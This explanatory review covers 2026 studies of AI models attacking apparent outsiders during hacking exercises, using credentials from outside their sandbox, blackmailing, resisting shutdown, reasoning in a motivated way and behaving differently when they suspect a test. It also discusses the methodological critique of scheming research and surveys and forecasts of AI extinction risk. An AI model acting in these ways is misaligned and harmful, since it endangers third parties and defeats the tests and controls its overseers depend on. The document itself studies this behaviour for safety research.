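In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the point where the model was about to submit its code. They edited its summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" greatly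 reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

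Anthropic's replays gave different results. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might get hurt. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edits made clear that it was dealing with real developers.

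The two sets of results may be compatible. Anthropic's successful edit came early and changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI's edits came later and changed the facts available to it. Anthropic suggests that the model builds up "momentum". If so, a warning might work best before the model has formed a plan. Testing this would require varying the timing and type of edit separately, which neither team seems to have done.

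Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning" as a second explanation. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. In one, a model argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model they compared, and all of the arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

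Random mistakes would go in both directions. But a model in a hacking exercise has some reason to expect that everything it encounters is part of the exercise, which could also bias its mistakes in one direction. In September 2026, Anthropic ran a relevant check on an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fresh copies of the model that were shown the same computer output without the preceding run were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. The context therefore biased the model's reading, but it included both the task and a false assurance that there was no internet access, so we can't tell from this check which was responsible.

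### Other scenarios and newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them to see whether the July behaviour was a fluke. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it and offered opportunities to attack outsiders.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
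|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column matters as much as the numbers. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same tendency might have gone ahead, so a good score on a propensity test can easily reflect inability rather than good behaviour.

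The rates also depend heavily on who builds the test. Anthropic recreated its own earlier incident as a challenge that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, those two newer models had rates of 1% or less. Both results are valid, but each applies only to the situations tested, so quoting either as a property of the model alone is misleading.

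A still newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did much better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model should stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

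Anthropic and UK AISI differ on why newer models behave better. Anthropic thinks training has probably helped. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which is better evidence than a comparison of old and new models. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), part of the same investigation as the 100 scenarios, researchers could not rule out that newer models were simply better at noticing alignment tests.

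Some tests find very little misbehavior. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed no such attempts. Two Claude models often refused to help with safety-related work, but they did so openly, which is inconvenient but very different from pretending to help.

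### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Before most of these results came out, a group of AISI's own researchers had warned the field about its methods. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those projects produced impressive anecdotes. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of them with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, later reviewed the videos and found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teacher had just signed.

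Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming. Researchers rely on striking anecdotes, such as a single transcript in which a model appears to plot. They often lack a control condition, so nobody knows how often the behaviour would occur without the supposed cause. Their prompts can cue the behaviour, as Nim's teacher did. For example, the model that disabled its simulated oversight had been told to succeed "at all costs". They describe the results in words like "scheming" or "wants", which already imply a conclusion about the model's mind. The underlying problem is that researchers lack a theory precise enough for them to tell which results would count against it.

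These seem like fair criticisms of much of the work up to 2025, though not equally fair to all of it.

 Lynch and colleagues did have a control condition, and Schlatter and colleagues went on to vary their prompts systematically.

Researchers who run such tests can reply that an extreme scenario is sometimes the right one. Engineers crash cars into concrete blocks without claiming that such crashes are typical. One clear case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. UK AISI defended its attention to the July incident in much this way, calling the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". The comparison with apes is also imperfect. Terrace wanted to know whether Nim had language, whereas malicious code is a problem for a software maintainer whatever is happening inside the model. These replies work well for claims that a behaviour is possible, but not for claims about how often it happens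 or why.

The 2026 studies partly address the critique. Järviniemi and colleagues address it most fully. They used 100 scenarios instead of one story, compared eight models, and ran replays that changed one body of evidence while holding the rest of the situation fixed. Souly and colleagues published a result in which no sabotage occurred, and the field needs such results to avoid collecting only alarming cases. The July incident answers part of the complaint about contrived prompts, since nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, though it was still a hacking exercise with the safeguards off.

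Loaded language can make a model look better or worse than the evidence supports. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets in other tests because they believed the targets were simulated. This explanation made the models look better, but Anthropic withdrew it in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. UK AISI found a related difficulty when it studied cheating in hacking tests. Models that admitted to an action often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

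Theory remains the weakest part of this research. "Momentum" and "motivated reasoning" are reasonable hypotheses, but they were proposed after the behaviour they are meant to explain had been observed. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence about causes is fairly indirect because they lack information about how the companies trained the models.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can distort results in either direction, depending on what the model has detected.

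A model that notices its surroundings are simulated may attack a fictional developer much as a person might rob a bank in a video game, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. However, in July, Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them, so a model's claim that its surroundings are simulated doesn't guarantee that it would behave better in real ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model believes a test is simulated.

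Suppose instead that a model notices that someone is testing its alignment. It may then behave well for the occasion, and the test will make it look safer than it is. When Lynch and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model had written, they found that it blackmailed in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% where it said it was a test. (They did not assign those beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.)

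A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and *u* its rate in the others. The rate that evaluators observe is

$$r = p\,a + (1-p)\,u$$

For Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 scenarios, *r* was 60%, and the model raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. Excluding those runs would leave *r* between about 59% and 61%, whatever the model did in them.

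*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model this suspicious misbehaved in 3% of all runs, its rate in the 4% of runs where it suspected nothing could be anything from zero to 75%. This range doesn't apply directly to Mythos 5.2, because its 3.1% figure comes from a different test. But Anthropic itself says that the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

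Even these calculations are a bit generous, because they are based on what models write down. Mythos 5's output rarely mentioned an alignment test during the task, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, its answers included alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The model may have recognized the test without mentioning it, or the question may have prompted the idea.

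### From a percentage to "models seek power"

Newspaper reports often move quickly from "model X did Y in Z% of test runs" to "AI models seek power". Take the most dramatic figure above, that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of AISI's simulated runs. To get from there to the general claim, one would need evidence for each of the following:

1. *The count is accurate.* Researchers use other language models to sort thousands of pages of transcripts, and can check only some of them by hand. An error of a few points would not matter much at 60%, but it would at 0.3%.
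2. *The model wasn't confused about what it was allowed to do.* Clearer instructions removed o3's resistance to shutdown, so that result tells us little about power. They reduced Mythos 5's attacks in the replays but did not end them, which makes confusion a less satisfactory explanation there.
3. *The behaviour carries over to ordinary use.* If one real task in 100,000 offered a similar temptation, a 60% rate would mean six attempts per million tasks, before counting any that safeguards stopped. Nobody has good figures for the first number. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, and found four serious incidents of unauthorised access, but that search was for a particular kind of incident and is not a rate for customers.
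4. *The model was after power, and not just doing something harmful.* Malicious code can give access to other people's computers, which is a form of power, and in the software-library incident Mythos 5 even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed. Instrumental convergence predicts that models would do this sort of thing with many different goals, and would stop when the extra power was no use. To test that, researchers would have to change the goal while keeping the opportunity the same. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.
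5. *Other models do it too.* The rates in AISI's scenarios ran from 0% to 60%. "Some models, in some situations" is well supported, but "models" without qualification is not.
6. *The behaviour lasts beyond the task.* An agent that grabs an account to finish a job and then stops is not building up power. For loss of control, the worrying case is an agent that keeps what it gains, uses it for later goals and resists people who try to take it back. The accounts that one agent left for others in July are a small step in that direction, since later agents did use them, but they were all working on the same exercise.

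## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Tests on today's models can't show how likely a future loss of control is, so people who want a number often turn to surveys of AI researchers. Two results are often cited. In one survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. Neither figure proves whether the field is frightened, because a researcher can give such an outcome a 5% chance and still worry more about something else, and because most of the people invited to each survey never answered.

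### How the two largest surveys worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a survey that Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran in October 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They looked for the addresses of everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI research venues (five conferences and a journal), and wrote to the 20,066 people whose addresses they found. They offered each person $50, after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate, and 2,778 responded. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so many of the results rest on several hundred answers.

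This survey was the third in a series that began in 2016. A fourth followed in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists its results as "coming soon", so the figures here describe opinion in late 2023. Opinion can change quickly. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047.

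O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London (UCL), ran their survey in June and July 2024. They collected 165,226 names from papers that had appeared since 2020 in four AI-related sections of a large online archive, and emailed 99,516 of these people, chosen at random. They offered no payment. They surveyed a broader group than AI Impacts did, since they also included people who use AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey was only in English, and 8% of those who gave a country worked in China.

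The two teams also asked different kinds of questions. Grace and colleagues mostly asked for probabilities and dates. O'Donovan and colleagues think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, so they used lists of possible harms, statements to agree or disagree with, and one open question. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, explains that the team valued the answers for what they reveal about researchers' current perceptions of risk, not for their "predictive power".

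### What the 5% is a probability of

Grace and colleagues asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Each respondent was supposed to get the question in the table's top row and one of the other three.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that outperform people at every task have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
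| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines all said some version of "researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity." This slightly oversimplifies the four questions behind the figure. Three of them cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so a respondent who expects people to survive but lose all control over their future could also answer 5%. The fourth tells respondents to assume that the AI it asks about will exist. Only one of the four sets a time limit, which is 100 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and says some evidence suggests the share is low.

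A small example shows how the mean can be much higher than the median. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median, the middle of the list, is 5%. The mean is 16.3% because the two highest answers raise it. Without the 80% answer, the mean would drop to about 9% and the median would still be 5%.

*How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) ranks every answer from the 2022 survey by the probability it gave to the worst outcome, showing how widely answers varied around the median of 5%. In the 2023 survey, one in ten respondents gave at least a 25% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, and 38% gave it at least a 10% chance.

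Whether to quote the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median fairly describes a middling respondent. The mean is the probability you would get, on average, by adopting the view of a respondent picked at random. It also depends more on a few high answers, some of which may come from people who write 50% when they have no idea. The field doesn't agree on either number. On the question with the 16.2% mean, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 23 percentage points.

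There was more agreement that the outcome is possible. Asked to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome.

### Why so few named it as their greatest worry

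O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 non-blank answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into draft categories, then the team revised the categories and coded the rest, giving each answer up to three labels. Existential risk came to 3.4%, and alignment and control to 4.0%. The biggest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

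This result is consistent with a median probability of 5%. If 100 researchers all thought there was a 5% chance that AI would one day cause human extinction, 97 of them could still be more troubled by fake news or unemployment, because they regard those as near certain or already here. A survey of this group would find a median probability of 5%, but only 3% would name extinction as their greatest worry.

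In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave some researchers a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system would do exactly what it was asked to do and not what people wanted. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally, however, think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

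Still, the two figures are somewhat hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of everyone dying is enormous, and you might expect someone who really believed in it to worry about it more than about misinformation. Perhaps many respondents think the danger is a long way off, or that others will deal with it. Or perhaps people give 5% when asked and then forget about it. O'Donovan and colleagues did not also ask for a probability, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

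The 3% also depends on how the coders divided the answers into categories. "Existential risk" was one of about fifty, and there were separate categories for alignment and control, human disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). Together, these five categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could count in several. That is slightly more than malicious use alone, but a fair comparison would also combine the categories for misuse. Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However the answers are grouped, loss of control was a minority worry in the summer of 2024. A few respondents explicitly said they did not share it, including one who feared what people would do with much stupider AI, not a rogue superintelligence.

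When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about risks and benefits overall, 87% said that the benefits outweigh the risks or balance them, and 9% said that the risks are greater. We can't infer much about extinction from this, since many of the optimists in the 2023 survey also gave it a serious chance. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, Luye Bao and two co-authors grouped people by their views of both risks and benefits. The largest group, at 41%, expected both to be high.

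Belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can, seems to raise both hope and fear. About half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, though the survey didn't define the term. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, as Tech Brew (2025) reported, to see more benefits than risks overall. Tech Brew also noted that the fieldwork came before the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It is hard to guess how their release would have changed the worries people listed.

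### The people who didn't answer

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, while AI Impacts gives 4% in defending its own survey by comparison. Both figures are correct, but they are based on different groups of people.

| | October 2023 survey | Summer 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (13.8%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | about 2,640 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
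| Kept for analysis | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

The 7.6% response rate for the UCL survey includes everyone who started it, while the 4% includes only people whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues used. They excluded a fifth of the completed surveys because the respondent had not ticked a consent box. AI Impacts quotes 15% for its own survey, which includes anyone who entered an answer, whether or not they finished. This is a bit higher than the 13.8% in the table because it leaves out 1,607 addresses that didn't work. The 15% should therefore be compared with something like 7.6%, not 4%, though even this comparison is inexact because some people who "started" the UCL survey may have opened it and answered nothing. If we count only people who finished, the rates are 13% for AI Impacts and 5% for the UCL survey. AI Impacts clearly had the higher response rate, by a factor of two or two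 and a half rather than almost four.

AI Impacts also complains that O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL didn't choose their population transparently. This seems a bit harsh, since they name the four archive sections and the dates they used and say they selected at random, although they do call their method "purposive, convenience sampling".

A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who answered have different opinions from those who didn't. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond to the 2023 survey, a concern to which AI Impacts has several replies.

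AI Impacts' invitation described the subject vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and did not mention risk. Bostrom and Müller were less careful in the survey they report in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which dates from before 2014. Their letter to leading researchers said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, whose title hinted fairly clearly at risk. AI Impacts also reports that 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page, so few people can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

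Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is the best evidence against the objection that the survey attracted people who were anxious about AI, because people who had hardly thought about the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey for that reason. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, and this group would include nearly all the safety specialists.

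That deals with one kind of bias but not with others. Researchers who find such questions silly may have stayed away, whatever their other views. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part why they did so. Only twelve replied, which is far too few to support a conclusion. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected such research to have. Researchers can also compare the observable traits of people who responded and people who didn't. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey of conference authors that ran mostly in 2019, found that 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents were men. This is reassuring about gender but says little about other differences. In the 2023 survey, women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about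 a tenth of the population. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, and they gave higher estimates of risk, so their underrepresentation would lower the overall estimate.

How much bias would it take to matter? On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8% of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. Let *x* be the share of non-respondents who would have done the same. With a 15% response rate, the share in the whole population is

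$$0.15 \times 57.8\% + 0.85\,x$$

The population's median falls below 5% once this share is less than half, which happens when *x* is less than about 49%. That is only nine percentage points below the share among respondents, and a difference of that size would not be very surprising. For the share in the whole population to fall to one fifth, *x* would have to be about 13%. A modest response bias could therefore move the median below 5%, but it would take a very strong one to make the worried researchers a small minority.

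### How much the wording matters

In the table of extinction questions, people asked about a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in general. The medians were 10% and 5%, and the means were 19.4% and 16.2%. This is odd because the first event is a case of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Chance is not a very likely explanation with samples of this size, and the order was the same in 2022. Naming a way for the disaster to happen may make it easier to imagine.

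Trends can also depend on the question asked. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that researchers gave for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The framing of a question affects predicted dates even more. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, though they ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The researchers don't know why they differ, and they acknowledge that such effects count against reading any single answer as an accurate forecast.

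The way the question was asked made an even larger difference in an experiment outside the survey, by Karger and colleagues. College graduates first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Perhaps AI researchers who write 5% also have a much smaller probability in mind.

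AI Impacts doubts that the 5% figure is a rounding error. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% but felt they had to enter a whole number would presumably put 0% or 1%. Many people also answered 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express one in a million. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to consider comparisons such as lightning, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good reasons to reject the rounding explanation, but they are less convincing against a milder worry that asking for a percentage leads people to think of the risk as a few per cent. As far as AI Impacts knows, researchers have observed the lightning effect only once, and nobody has tested it on AI specialists in this survey.

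O'Donovan and colleagues object more broadly. They point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The claim that it leaves no room isn't entirely fair. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents about everyday harms before mentioning extinction, and they also asked about eleven worrying scenarios. The spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 73% for dangerous groups having engineered viruses and other powerful tools.

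In response to the suspicion that it might shape its results to please its funders, AI Impacts says that money for such work has been easy to find and that it spent much of it on paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. Readers have to take its word that funding was easy to find. The team also registered its analysis in advance and published the questions, which probably counts for more.

The UCL survey has wording effects too, but they are harder to measure because each question had only one version. The phrase "What one thing" limits respondents to a single worry. O'Donovan and colleagues also took their list of possible harms from a survey of the British public. This made comparison possible, but the list may leave out harms that specialists would have chosen.

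### Is 5% a measurement?

Even a survey with a perfect sample and perfect wording can only collect guesses. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that a figure like this "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it, an objection that could also apply to the survey's 5%.

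Grace and colleagues say of their AI Impacts survey that the respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth". They also note that when answers differ so widely, most must be far from correct, although the average of many poor guesses is sometimes fairly accurate.

AI Impacts gives two reasons for collecting the numbers anyway. The first is that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been comforting if true. The survey showed it was false, and would have done so whether the median was 5% or 3%. The second is that a government that decides to speed up or slow down a technology is already relying on a guess about the future, and a published guess from thousands of informed people may be better than a minister's unstated one.

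Both reasons seem sound, but they don't justify conclusions as strong as those in the headlines. The survey supports the claim that a substantial share of AI researchers think the risk isn't negligible. It doesn't establish that there is a 5% chance of human extinction, because that would also require some reason to think researchers' guesses are reliable, which the survey can't provide.

### Knowledge, concern and selection

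Researchers might worry more about catastrophic AI risks if they knew the arguments for them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts, and 111 (about 10%) took part. (P(doom) is slang for one's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Among participants, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis underlying most of the theoretical case for AI power-seeking. Because the sample was small, the true share who had heard of it could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, and that range doesn't account for who chose to answer. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such ideas.

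Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. The arguments may well persuade people who encounter them, but the same pattern could appear even if the arguments persuaded nobody. People who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and those who find it unconvincing at first are unlikely to learn its vocabulary. The 2023 survey suggests that the arguments' effect on probability estimates is modest at most, since people who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Testing this properly would require explaining the arguments to a randomly chosen half of a group and comparing the two halves.

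Survey estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is asked. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety asked attendees for their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. When AI researchers were asked a similar question in 2023 about the next 100 years, their median answer was 5%.

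The surveys differ in date and wording, but most of the gap between their results probably comes from who took part. People tend to go into AI safety because they already think the danger is serious, and the organisers then choose whom to invite from among them. Many of those invited will have read the same essays, so their 59 answers are not independent judgements. This doesn't mean they are wrong. People at a conference on flood defences would probably give a higher chance of flooding than house-builders would, but neither group's estimate would be enough to decide how high to build a flood wall.

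### What researchers want done about it

AI researchers sometimes agree more on how to respond to a risk than on the risk itself. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents thought that society should give AI safety research more priority. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, to include work on long-term existential risk, on making algorithms easier to interpret, and on policies to spread the benefits of AI. They also tried a version that added research on bias, in case this drew in people with more immediate concerns, and found no significant difference.

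O'Donovan and colleagues report broadly similar results from a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of these, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly, and 76% thought that scaling up the AI methods of the time was unlikely to lead to AGI. Those who doubted scaling may still expect AGI to be reached another way, so their answer is weaker evidence against an eventual loss of control than it may seem.

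AI researchers were split in 2023 on how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked them what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

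Three years of rapid progress may well have changed some researchers' minds. But the answers to the two questions could differ even if no one's opinion has changed, because a researcher could want companies to slow down at the frontier and be happy for the rest of AI to speed up. Measuring how far opinion has moved would require repeating the 2023 question with respondents chosen in the same way.

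## Why forecasters who debate the risk still disagree

Someone answering a survey can put the risk at 5% without defending that number or hearing why a colleague chose 50%. If experts disagree mainly because they know different things, a long debate should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge predictions, has tried this twice, and both times the estimates barely changed. Forecasters have since come closer to agreeing on how much AI will matter, apparently because of what AI systems went on to do.

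### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a measured record of very accurate predictions, usually about world events in the next year or two. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both in teams, and FRI paid for reasons that persuaded other people.

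FRI could not wait until 2100 to pay the most accurate forecasters, so for questions about the years after 2030, it rewarded participants for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

| By 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
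| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The first two rows come from an account Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) and count only the AI specialists as experts, about 30 people. The last two come from FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Summaries of the tournament often quote the 6% and 1% as if they were about AI, which doubles the experts' figure and nearly triples the superforecasters'.

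Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if people weigh evidence as an ideal reasoner would, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no one can check their forecasts for decades. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

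The first observation is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who sincerely thought the danger was a few decades away would forecast the same way. The second is harder to explain without bias, though people of all opinions tend to overestimate how many others agree with them.

Participants may also have debated less than the design suggests. In comments under the institute's announcement, several described slow exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates, and one waited so long for feedback that the details had faded from memory by the time it came. Another commenter said 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out.

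People who scored better at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, the median estimate for extinction was 0.24%, close to the superforecasters' figure. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored well because they were good at predicting each other's answers, which may only mean that they belong to a small community and talk to each other a lot.

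### Eleven against eleven

Some readers of the tournament results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. FRI tested both suspicions in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

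They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the initial gap doesn't measure how much experts in general disagree. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the opposing view.

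The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the debate, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

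"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. AI systems taking permanent control of a large and prosperous human population would not count. Partly for this reason, one concerned participant lowered their estimate after deciding that a takeover was more likely than they had thought but a catastrophe in this sense was less likely. The two groups' numbers therefore do not measure how they differ on loss of control. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors does not fully explain the gap either, because when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

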